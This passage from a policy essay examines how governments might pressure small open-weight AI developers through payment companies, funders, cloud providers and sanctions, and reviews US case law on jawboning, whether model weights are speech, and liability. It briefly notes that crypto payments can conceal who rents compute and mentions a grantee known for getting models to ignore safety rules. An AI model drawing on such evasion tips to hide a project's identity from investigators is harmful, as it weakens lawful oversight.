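Mistakes are also hard to undo. Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it has blocked, according to EMM Legal. In a sealed civil case in New York, Circle froze 16 business wallets, including one belonging to a "bridge", a program that moves many users' tokens between blockchains. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* concludes that nobody had manually checked what that wallet was.

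An AI developer who posts a stablecoin address on a donation page shows the issuer which address to block. But Tether's freezes from 2023 to 2025 averaged about $450,000, and investigators have little reason to request a freeze against a hobbyist who has broken no law. Chroma's donation page also lists a Bitcoin address, which no issuer can freeze.

### What the US stablecoin law requires

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out a "lawful order" to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or stop them from moving. Under the act's text (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*), such an order must come from a court or a federal agency acting within its powers. An informal letter from officials would not qualify, although issuers can still choose to act on one.

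The act also makes issuers subject to the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. They must monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and follow sanctions rules. They must also certify that they have set up programmes to do this, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. A Senate Banking Committee fact sheet from before the act passed says that foreign issuers, too, must be able to freeze tokens if Americans trade their coins. That matters for Tether, which is based in El Salvador. Most of the act will not take effect until there are final rules or, failing those, until January 18, 2027, according to CryptoSlate.

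Stablecoin issuers will have to identify their customers, but this may reveal little about small developers because issuers' direct customers are mostly exchanges and trading firms. A developer who receives tokens from a supporter has no account with Circle or Tether. The exchange where they sell the tokens is more likely to have their name.

### Buying compute with cryptocurrency

A developer could avoid that exchange by spending the tokens directly on compute, and some providers accept them. The GPU rental companies Vast.ai and Runpod have let customers add credit in cryptocurrency through outside processors. Runpod has told customers that the processor may check their identity. Sogni, which generates images on a network of machines belonging to many owners, accepts USDC, USDT and its own token as well as cards. It mainly sells the use of finished models, so it is closer to a substitute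 for Civitai's image generator than for a rented cluster.

A cloud provider that has to check its customers' identities can still do so when they pay in cryptocurrency. Google announced in 2022 that some of its cloud customers could pay in cryptocurrency through Coinbase, but they would still have accounts with Google. A group that wants 64 H100s for a month would probably have to sign a contract in someone's name anyway. Cryptocurrency is more useful for hiding who is behind a small order, such as the $1,000 fine-tune on eight chips, because a provider that skips identity checks would not even have a card number to give investigators.

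A cryptocurrency payment would leave an address on a public blockchain, which investigators can trace years later. If the tokens came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court order could reveal who bought them. If the developer paid with donated tokens, tracing them may lead investigators to the donor instead.

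## Who funds diffuse AI developers

Tracing a payment to a donor helps a government only if the donor has something to lose and the project needs the donor's money. Funders of large projects usually announce themselves, and their money is hard to replace. Small projects can often manage without a funder, because the most valuable thing they receive is a model that a company has released for free.

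### Investors

Nous Research is an example of an informal group that grew with investors' money. It began as volunteers who met online and fine-tuned Meta's Llama models. In April 2025 the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm supplied almost all of a $50 million funding round, according to Fortune (2025). Investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund M12 supplied another $90 million in October 2026, according to *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026). Nous's chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, called that sum "modest in modern fundraising". The company is spending it on a business version of Hermes, its open-source AI agent.

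Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and trains open models, has a similar funding history. Prime Intellect (2024) announced a first round of $5.5 million, led by two cryptocurrency investors, Distributed Global and CoinFund. The venture capital firm Founders Fund led the next round, of $15 million, according to Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025). In July 2026 Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined a $130 million round that valued the company at $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). The announcement of that round, which Intel Capital also published, put total funding at over $150 million.

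Both companies relied on cryptocurrency investors early on and later attracted investment from some of the largest technology companies. To sell shares to investors, a project needs a legal company with directors and an address. A project that raises venture capital therefore usually stops being a diffuse developer, and a government can threaten it directly.

Investors can't normally take their money back, so pressure on them mainly affects a developer's next funding round. Nous went about a year and a half between its last two rounds. Prime Intellect may not need another soon, since it has over 6,000 customers and its revenue is running at more than $100 million a year. It is also an enabler, so investors who influenced its rules for customers could affect thousands of other developers.

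### Grants and donated computing time

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that backs Civitai, also gives grants to independent developers. When it launched the programme in 2023, a16z said that even fine-tuning takes significant GPU resources and that it wanted to spare developers the pressure to make a profit. The first recipients included someone making "uncensored" fine-tunes, according to The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program*.

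Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, named the recipients in a16z's third batch but not the amounts. They include Jaret Burkett, who makes tools for training image models on consumer hardware, and Pliny, a pseudonymous developer known for getting models to ignore their safety rules. Someone at a16z presumably knows where it sent Pliny's money, so a court order to the firm might reveal who Pliny is.

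Other grants are small by the standards of AI companies but large for a hobbyist. AI Grant offers open-source projects $5,000 to $50,000 in cash or compute, "no strings attached". At $2.60 an hour, $50,000 buys about 19,000 H100 hours, enough for 50 two-day fine-tunes on eight chips. In 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose 14 projects to receive up to $100,000 each, according to Tech Brew (2024). Mozilla had asked specifically for small models that people could run without a cloud server. GitHub backed 11 open-source AI projects the same year (GitHub, 2024).

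EleutherAI has used most of these kinds of support. It started in 2020 as a group of programmers on Discord. The cloud company CoreWeave lent it the 96 Nvidia A100 chips it used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model it released in 2022. In 2023 it became a non-profit with 20 full-time scientists, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. LittleSis, a database of links between organisations, lists EleutherAI's donors as including the foundation Open Philanthropy and a US Department of Energy programme that provides supercomputer time.

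Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations often ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). OpenAI also began as a non-profit. The question suggests that foundations care about their reputations and would listen to a government's concerns. EleutherAI was still active in May 2026, when it published a retrospective on a summer research programme.

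Public supercomputers can support much larger projects. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on a French state supercomputer, with computing time worth about €3 million. A government can withhold this kind of support without threatening anyone, because it owns the machine or pays for it. Applicants have to give their names and describe their work, so someone planning a model the government would object to is unlikely to apply.

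### Tokens, donations and wages

Some projects pay contributors in their own cryptocurrency token. Bittensor, the best-known example, creates new tokens called TAO and gives them to people who do AI work for the network, check that work or run its sub-networks. Since December 2025 it has created about 3,600 TAO a day. At an assumed price of $200 per TAO, that is about $263 million a year, although only some of it pays for training models.

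The payments have value only because investors buy TAO, mostly on exchanges, so there is no donor to threaten. If large exchanges stopped trading TAO, its price would probably fall, and so would everyone's pay. Officials could also have pressured the network's operators. After a theft of about $8 million in July 2024, the operators put the network into a "safe mode" that stopped all transfers.

Funding for a project with tokens can be less anonymous than it sounds. Paradigm, a well-known American firm, made an investment in Nous that implied a value of $1 billion for Nous's tokens. Prime Intellect also had named companies and individuals as investors, although its early plan was to let people own shares of a model in return for computing power, code, data or money.

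Donations and subscriptions usually pass through payment companies, which can block them, but the donors are often anonymous, as Chroma's was. Developers who pay the $1,000 or so for a fine-tune from their own wages have no outside funder.

### Free models are the largest subsidy

A released model saves a small project far more than any of these grants. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Alibaba trained Qwen-2 72B, the model that Anthracite fine-tuned, on about 7 trillion tokens, so the total was about

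6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training Qwen-2 at 40% utilisation would take about 2.1 million H100 hours and cost $5.5 million at $2.60 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Anyone who fine-tunes it on eight H100s for two days therefore gets about 5,500 times as much computing work free as they pay for.

The best free models are also close to the best paid ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on an index of general ability and counted the days since a public closed model had first matched each open one. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Hy4, from China's Tencent,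 came between them with 326, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*.

Other measurements give a larger gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. The benchmark analysis found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, whereas Raschka put that model 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind at its release.

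Companies give models away for commercial reasons. Free weights can win users for a company's paid services. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. Businesses are turning to open models partly because cheaper models can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much as frontier models for many routine tasks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

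Pressure on a small project's donors doesn't affect this subsidy, because the donors didn't pay for the base model and don't control its release. The project receives the whole benefit when it downloads the file. To affect it, a government would have to press the companies that release models, and the two highest-scoring models come from China. If Amazon had never released Ergo, developers could still have downloaded Kimi or Hy4.

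A free model can still be expensive to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than 17 H100 chips can hold. To run it, a group would probably rent three eight-chip servers for about $1,500 a day. Fine-tuning it would cost more. Hobbyists mostly build on smaller models, but a group that wants to modify the best one may need a sponsor.

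### How exposed each funder is

The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much pressure on the funder would affect the developer.

| Support | Is the funder named? | Regulator or official with power over it | Reputation at stake | Can the developer replace it? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Almost always | Treasury; securities regulators | Some | Slowly, if the sum is large | High for large projects |
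| Foundation and company grants | Usually | Tax authorities, for foundations | A lot | Often, because most are small | Medium |
| Donated compute and cloud credits | Usually | Export-control officials | Some | Yes, for small jobs | Medium |
| Public research computing | Yes | The government itself | A lot | Only with a large budget | Very high |
| Donations and subscriptions | Often not, but the payment company is | Financial regulators | Little for donors | Partly, with cryptocurrency | Medium |
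| Crypto tokens | Early investors are; later buyers mostly aren't | Securities regulators | Little | With difficulty | Medium |
| The developer's own wages | No separate funder | None | None | No need | Close to zero |
| Released models | Yes | Export-control officials, for American companies | Some | Yes, with another model | Close to zero after release |

Investors that can be identified aren't necessarily easy to deter. Suppose a venture capital firm expects to make $20 million from an investment that carries a 1% chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1 million, so the firm should still invest. A cloud provider that makes $200 from a fine-tune would refuse the customer even if the chance of the same penalty were far lower.

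Large investors can also fight back politically. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reported that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Such a firm may have more influence in Washington than the officials who want to threaten it.

### Attempts to pressure funders

The clearest legal pressure on AI funders applies to investment in China. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences. It also requires them to report investments in Chinese companies whose models exceed 10²³ operations. The rule doesn't cover grants to volunteer projects in the US or France.

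American investors had started to pull back before the rule existed. In June 2023, as Washington's scrutiny grew, the venture capital firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm. A House committee began investigating four other investors in July, and one of them, GGV Capital, announced a similar split in September. But Sequoia's former Chinese arm, now called HongShan, became an early investor in Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, so the pressure on Sequoia did not deprive Moonshot of an experienced backer.

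Lawsuits can make investors pay for what a company they funded did. Music companies sued two backers of the file-sharing service Napster in 2003, almost two years after it had shut down. One of them, the German media group Bertelsmann, settled with Universal for $60 million and with Warner for $110 million. In an AI case, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, alleging that Google had contributed money, staff and technology. A judge let the claims against Google proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. These cases could make investors more careful, although in both, the developer was a company that the plaintiffs could also sue.

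Public campaigns have had mixed results. Johnston's article was part of one campaign, in which the watchdog group The Midas Project surveyed 18 of a16z's most notorious investments. They included a platform with thousands of deepfake models, a description that fits Civitai. a16z did not respond to a request for comment. Payment companies had already got Civitai to ban models of real people by then, so its card processors seem to have influenced its rules more than criticism of its investor did.

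Campaigners had more success with Kickstarter, which collects small pledges from the public. In December 2022, after protests from artists, it suspended a campaign by Unstable Diffusion, a group building a model for pornographic images. The group lost the roughly $56,000 it had raised in pledges, but it carried on and later launched its own image service.

### Large budgets and small ones

Funding gives a government leverage over projects that their members can't afford. At WikiLeaks' average donation of $35, raising the $18 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than 500,000 donors. A few venture capital firms could provide it in a week, but they are accountable to their own investors, and many would avoid a project that the Treasury had warned them about. If funders withdraw from a project with no revenue and nobody replaces the money within a few months, the run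 may never start. Prime Intellect's $150 million would pay for about 80% of a run of 10²⁶ operations if the company spent it all on compute, so open projects with similar backing can afford work that regulators care about.

Such projects are rarely diffuse, which weakens this argument. Nous and Prime Intellect have executives, offices and bank accounts, so a government that dislikes what they do can threaten them directly. Pressure on investors adds the most leverage when the company is abroad but its investors are at home, which is the situation the Treasury's rule addresses.

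Lack of money seldom limits small projects. Even a complete ban on outside funding would not reduce the budget of a developer with $1,000 in savings. It would mainly affect mid-sized groups, whose projects cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chroma was in this range, and losing a major backer could have stopped it or made it much smaller.

Funders could influence the developers they support more precisely by attaching conditions to their money than by withdrawing it. A foundation could split a $50,000 grant in half and pay the second half only after an outside tester had checked the model for dangerous abilities. The developer would then lose $25,000 by publishing too early. But this works only before the model is published, and a developer who dislikes the conditions can apply to a funder like AI Grant, which attaches none.

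## Legal limits on government pressure

American banks, foundations and cloud providers can drop a developer for almost any reason, but an official who threatens them into doing it may be breaking the law. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech, and since 1963 the Supreme Court has applied that ban to officials who get private companies to suppress it for them. The amendment doesn't restrict companies acting on their own, so Civitai and itch.io had no First Amendment claim against the payment firms.

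### Booksellers, card companies and insurers

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission couldn't ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and gave the lists to local police. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned his stock after a policeman called to ask what he had done about them. Four publishers sued, and in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them. It reasoned that people rarely ignore an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution, even when the official calls it advice.

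Sheriff Thomas Dart of Cook County, Illinois, put similar pressure on card companies in 2015. He wanted to close the adult section of Backpage.com, a classified ads site, and wrote to Visa and Mastercard telling them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to pay for ads there. Dart turned to letters after Backpage had won several lawsuits over laws against sex ads, Courthouse News reported. Both companies complied and cut off payments for all of Backpage's ads, including those unrelated to sex, according to WILMap's *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County*.

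A federal appeals court ordered Sheriff Thomas Dart to stop pressuring Visa to cut off Backpage. A county sheriff has no regulatory power over Visa, but the judges thought a demand signed by a sheriff was still a threat. Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, compared the tactic to killing someone by cutting off their oxygen instead of shooting them.

The leading case is now NRA v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA). Her department was already investigating insurance policies that the NRA endorsed, and three insurers admitted that some of the policies broke state law, according to Howe, in *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute*.

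Vullo allegedly went much further in private. The National Rifle Association's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) describes a meeting in which she told the insurance market Lloyd's that it could avoid liability for similar violations elsewhere if it helped her campaign against gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to reduce its NRA business. The chairman of the insurance broker Lockton told the NRA that his firm was leaving because it feared losing its New York licence.

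The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, which it had to assume were true at that stage, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must show that, in context, a reasonable person could take the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts usually consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official regulates the company or mentioned any consequences, and whether the company felt threatened. Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed that these factors are only guideposts.

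An official may therefore criticise a group, urge companies to avoid it and prosecute real violations, but may not threaten prosecution, or offer to forgo it, to silence the group. This is a problem for deterrence, which works by combining a threat with a promise to spare those who comply. Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's contained both, and in court that combination is strong evidence of coercion.

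The justices also understood why officials go after suppliers, quoting legal scholars who observed that intermediaries often care less about a speaker's message and so are less willing to anger a regulator. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* reproduces the passage. Trager and Zagorcheva gave much the same reason for expecting threats against a terrorist group's supporters to succeed.

By this test, the August 2025 letter from 47 attorneys general to payment companies about deepfake tools was probably lawful. The attorneys general have power over those companies, which counts against the letter, but they asked questions, named no penalty and concentrated on images made without consent. It would be harder to defend an official who privately told a model hub that an export licence depended on deleting a model that mocked the president.

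### Proving that the pressure caused the cut-off

A developer who sues also has to show that the government was responsible. In Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month after Vullo, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The users had no standing to sue because they couldn't link a particular official's demand to the removal of their own posts, or show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

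In a more recent case, officials stated that link themselves. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group with nearly 100,000 members who reported sightings of officers from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) around Chicago. Facebook's moderators had found only five posts or comments that broke their rules. On October 14, 2025, Facebook disabled the group, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that day that it had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations, that month. Bondi had told Fox News that her department contacted Apple about a similar app.

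Rosado and the company behind Eyes Up sued in February 2026. On April 17 Judge Jorge Alonso found that they were likely to win. In May the *Order Granting Planitiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) barred the officials from any "formal or informal" pressure on Facebook or Apple over the group and the app. The government tried to have the case dismissed in June, but on November 12 it agreed to make the ban permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech organisation that represented the plaintiffs. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) points out that President Trump had condemned this kind of pressure on his first day back in office.

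The May order bound the officials but didn't require Facebook or Apple to restore anything. Even if a developer won a similar order, a cloud provider could still decide that it no longer wanted a customer who attracts trouble.

Most officials won't publicize the pressure they put on companies. If an official calls a cloud provider and the provider closes a developer's account, citing "risk", the developer may never learn about the call. De-risking, in which a company drops a whole class of customers, makes the cause even harder to prove, because the company can truthfully say that nobody asked it to drop this particular developer. Anonymous developers who sue would probably have to reveal their identity, at least to the court, which could give the government the information it wanted.

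The NRA had the money and evidence to sue Vullo but got no damages. US officials have "qualified immunity" from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. In July 2025 an appeals court decided that this protected Vullo. The court reasoned that Bantam Books involved distributors of speech, and that a reasonable official in 2018 might not have known that the same rule covered insurers, which don't publish anything. The Supreme Court refused to review that decision on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

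Banks, chip sellers and cloud providers are like insurers in this respect, so the appeals court's distinction would have protected officials who pressed most AI enablers before 2024. Officials who do so now will find the argument harder to make because Vullo is a clear precedent. Immunity also doesn't stop a court from ordering an official to end the pressure, but such an order comes too late for a training project that has already lost its chips and volunteers.

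### Whether model weights are speech

These cases protect AI developers only if the government is trying to suppress their speech. A developer's blog post is plainly speech, but it is less clear whether a model file of 8.9 billion numbers is, and no American appeals court appears to have decided the question.

The closest precedents concern computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. In 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled for Bernstein. They considered source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to be speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. They objected that the licensing system set officials no firm deadline and gave applicants no proper way to challenge a refusal in court. But the full appeals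 court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The ruling is therefore influential but not binding.

The judges also limited their reasoning to source code and left open whether it applied to the machine-readable version of a program. Weights are more like the machine-readable version, because nobody learns much by reading them. In 2001 a different appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but let the government restrict it because of what it did when run.

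There are still decent arguments for treating weights as speech. Researchers publish them so that others can check and extend their work. Fine-tuners also make editorial choices. Anthracite, for instance, chose the prose it wanted its models to imitate, much as an editor chooses stories for an anthology. But people usually download a model to do a job, not to learn what its developer thinks. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI also declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, and those words are easier to defend as speech than weights are.

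Courts will probably give model weights some First Amendment protection, but how much may depend on why the government objects to the model. Protection is strongest when officials want a model removed because of the ideas it expresses, such as satire about them. A court would be more willing to allow removal because of what the model does, such as breaking into web browsers. Deepfake models are in between, since some of the images they make are illegal and others are parody.

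Motive may be particularly important when the enabler is a bank or a cloud provider. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested in Vullo that such cases fit the law on retaliation better than the law on censorship. In retaliation cases, officials can generally defend themselves by showing they would have acted the same way regardless of the speech. An official who had documented a model's ability to write working cyberattacks would have a much better defence than one who had only complained about its developer's politics.

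A developer whose speech claim fails could still argue that an agency exceeded its legal powers or denied them a fair hearing. Payday lenders made similar arguments after bank regulators allegedly pressed banks to drop them in a campaign known as Operation Choke Point. The lenders settled in 2019, when one regulator acknowledged that some of its staff had acted against its policies. That was about five years after they sued, and few volunteer projects could last that long.

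### Laws, licences and sanctions

Governments don't have to rely on informal threats. If they act openly, courts ask different questions.

| How the government acts | Main question for a court | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal demand | Is it a threat meant to suppress speech? | An official calls a model hub about one model |
| Statute | Does the law serve an important aim without restricting much more speech than necessary? | Congress fines clouds that host a banned model |
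| Licence | Are there clear standards, deadlines and a quick appeal? | Developers need permission to publish weights |
| Sanctions | Does the president have power over this property, and does an exemption apply? | The Treasury lists a developer |

Congress has already passed one law that threatens enablers to restrict a service that carries speech. In 2024 it told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and set penalties for app stores and hosting companies that continued to serve it after the deadline. They could owe up to $5,000 for each American user they helped keep access. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, accepting that Congress was worried about China's access to Americans' data and not just about what people said on TikTok. A statute against hosting particular models could survive on similar grounds if Congress showed a serious danger and defined the models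 narrowly, but a law aimed at models' political output would almost certainly fail.

A statute also sets out what enablers must do, and developers can challenge it without proving that officials secretly pressured an enabler. The disadvantage for the government is that Congress takes months or years to pass a law, and anyone can copy a model in minutes.

Licensing chips raises fewer speech problems than licensing models, because a chip isn't a message. A rule requiring permission to publish weights would face the objections that Bernstein raised. American export rules mostly avoid this conflict by exempting published software and technology.

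Courts give the government more freedom when it invokes terrorism. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), American activists wanted to teach two groups listed as terrorist organizations, one Kurdish and one Tamil, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could make this a crime, because even peaceful help can free up a group's resources and give it legitimacy. The activists could still say whatever they liked about the groups, as long as they acted independently. By the same reasoning, a developer who fine-tunes a model for a listed group could go to prison, but someone who publishes a model that the group later downloads faces much less legal risk.

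The main sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Congress added the exemption in 1988 to protect trade in books, films and similar works, and in 1994 extended it to any format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they halted parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Treasury interprets the exemption narrowly, so that it covers finished works but not payments to a sanctioned person to make new ones. Downloading a sanctioned developer's published weights might therefore be legal, while paying the same developer for a custom fine-tune would not be. Nobody has tested this in court, and a cautious hub would probably delete the weights anyway.

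The Treasury's powers also have a limit that could matter for software with no owner. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and GitHub promptly removed the code and suspended the accounts of some of its developers. GitHub restored the code after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish and discuss it. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could alter or control were not anyone's "property", so the sanctions law didn't cover them. Someone could make the same argument about an abandoned model that thousands of people have copied, but it wouldn't protect the developer's bank account, which is property.

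### When a supplier is liable for its customer

Private lawsuits could put pressure on enablers without any official getting involved, but two recent Supreme Court decisions have made them harder to win.

The first, Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), arose after an Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. His family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for helping the group by letting its supporters use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a company aids an attack only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it. The platforms had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and failing to remove its supporters was not enough to make them liable. The Court left open the possibility of liability when a company gives a terrorist unusual help or has a closer connection to the attack.

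In Cox v. Sony, decided on March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally, and Cox had kept serving many of those subscribers. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. To win in the Supreme Court, the companies had to show that Cox encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices ruled for Cox, although Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning (SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

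A cloud provider that rents H100s to anyone is in much the same position as Cox. Its chips have many lawful uses, so it is unlikely to owe damages just because a customer trained a model on pirated books, even if the publishers had complained. A company that hosts a "nudify" app and advertises what the app does is in a weaker position, although the Cox ruling covers only copyright and other laws may set different standards.

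These decisions keep *L*, the penalty a supplier expects for serving the wrong customer, low by default. This protects small developers, because suppliers have less reason to drop them as a precaution. A government that wants suppliers to be more careful must raise *L* itself, by statute or sanctions. Civil penalties under sanctions law, unlike damages under Cox, require no intent, so a cautious company will still worry far more about Treasury penalties than about copyright suits from the record industry.

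### Pressure to keep customers

Since August 2025 the US government has also threatened financial companies for dropping customers. On August 7 President Trump signed a "fair banking" order against banks cutting people off for their politics, religion or "lawful business activities". It requires regulators to make banks judge the risk of each customer individually. In October two bank regulators proposed to stop penalising banks for "reputation risk", the concern Vullo had raised in her letters.

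In December 2025 one of those regulators reported that nine large national banks had made "inappropriate distinctions" between lawful businesses. The affected industries it listed included adult entertainment, cryptocurrency, guns and coal, according to *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). An AI company that makes lawful sexual images could use that finding to argue for a bank account.

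The campaign reached the payment companies on March 26, 2026, when Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. The FTC (2026) told Visa that it could be investigated for refusing service in a way that breaks its own terms or is otherwise unfair. It also warned Visa not to tolerate banks on its network that drop customers for their political or religious views.

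The warning probably helps AI developers less than it first appears to. Payment companies mostly object to what models can make, not to their developers' politics. Their terms of service can also give them very broad discretion, as Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 does for anything that might harm its brand. A company that uses such a rule is hard to accuse of breaking its own terms, so the commission would have to argue instead that refusing service was unfair.

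Even so, the threat changes a payment company's calculation. If *q* is the chance of a penalty for dropping the customer and *M* is the size of that penalty, keeping the customer makes sense when *v* + *qM* > *pL*. Suppose a merchant earns its bank $3,000 a year and brings a 2% chance of a $200,000 charge, for an expected charge of $4,000. The bank would normally drop the merchant. But if dropping it carries a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty, keeping it also avoids an expected penalty of $2,000, which brings the benefit of keeping it to $5,000, more than the expected charge.

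Companies can face both threats over the same customer. The attorneys general asked payment firms to cut off deepfake sellers 15 days after Trump signed the order. Phillips and colleagues describe a bank that wants to stop serving an adult business because it fears human trafficking, but worries that someone will call the decision political. Such a bank has good reason to record evidence about each customer, which should reduce de-risking, but collecting that evidence may cost more than a small customer is worth.

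Ferguson's letters are themselves official threats about whom a private company serves. Unlike Vullo's threats, they demand more service rather than less, so they affect the companies most directly. Phillips and colleagues note that financial institutions are not public utilities and generally choose their own customers.

### Sanctions on a judge and an internet provider

Officials who make informal threats risk being sued by the target. Sanctions are formal and much harder to challenge, and the US government has used them against people far removed from terrorism or cybercrime.

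Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, the use of her credit cards and her Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her in August 2025. Amazon and Microsoft had no dispute with her, but the sanctions made it illegal for them to serve her. Whittaker (2026) reports in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* that the government cited her role in the court's investigation of alleged abuses by American troops in Afghanistan. More than a dozen members of the court are now under sanctions.

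Foreigners abroad have little constitutional protection against this pressure, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. Americans who work with them can still invoke their own rights, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing its sanctions on the International Criminal Court against two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep advising the court's prosecutor. Similarly, if a volunteer AI project had members in several countries, its American members might be the only ones able to claim that sanctions violated their freedom of speech.

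On August 26, 2026, the United States listed an enabler, the Italian collective Autistici/Inventati (A/I), under the terrorism order. A/I's volunteers had provided free email, websites and mailing lists to activists since 2001. The State Department said that left-wing extremists had used these services to plan attacks, but did not accuse the collective of organising any (Reddick, 2026, *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*). A/I rejected the accusations.

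Two days later the collective's .org address stopped working, and its Italian bank, Banca Etica, suspended its account to comply with the sanctions, which the bank condemned as political. Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) points out that the American organisation that runs .org addresses had not publicly said it acted on the Treasury's orders. On September 6, eleven days after the listing, A/I announced that it would close because its work could now bring legal and financial trouble to anyone connected with it. It had been hosting about 16,000 email addresses, 1,500 websites and 10,000 blogs.

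Sanctions hadn't stopped Aeza, the Russian bulletproof host, from growing. But A/I gave up because it had a registered association, a bank that obeyed the law and volunteers who worried about their friends. Sanctions therefore worked best on the host that was least like a criminal business. A volunteer-run model hub in Europe would be just as easy to close, even if the accusation against it were unfair.

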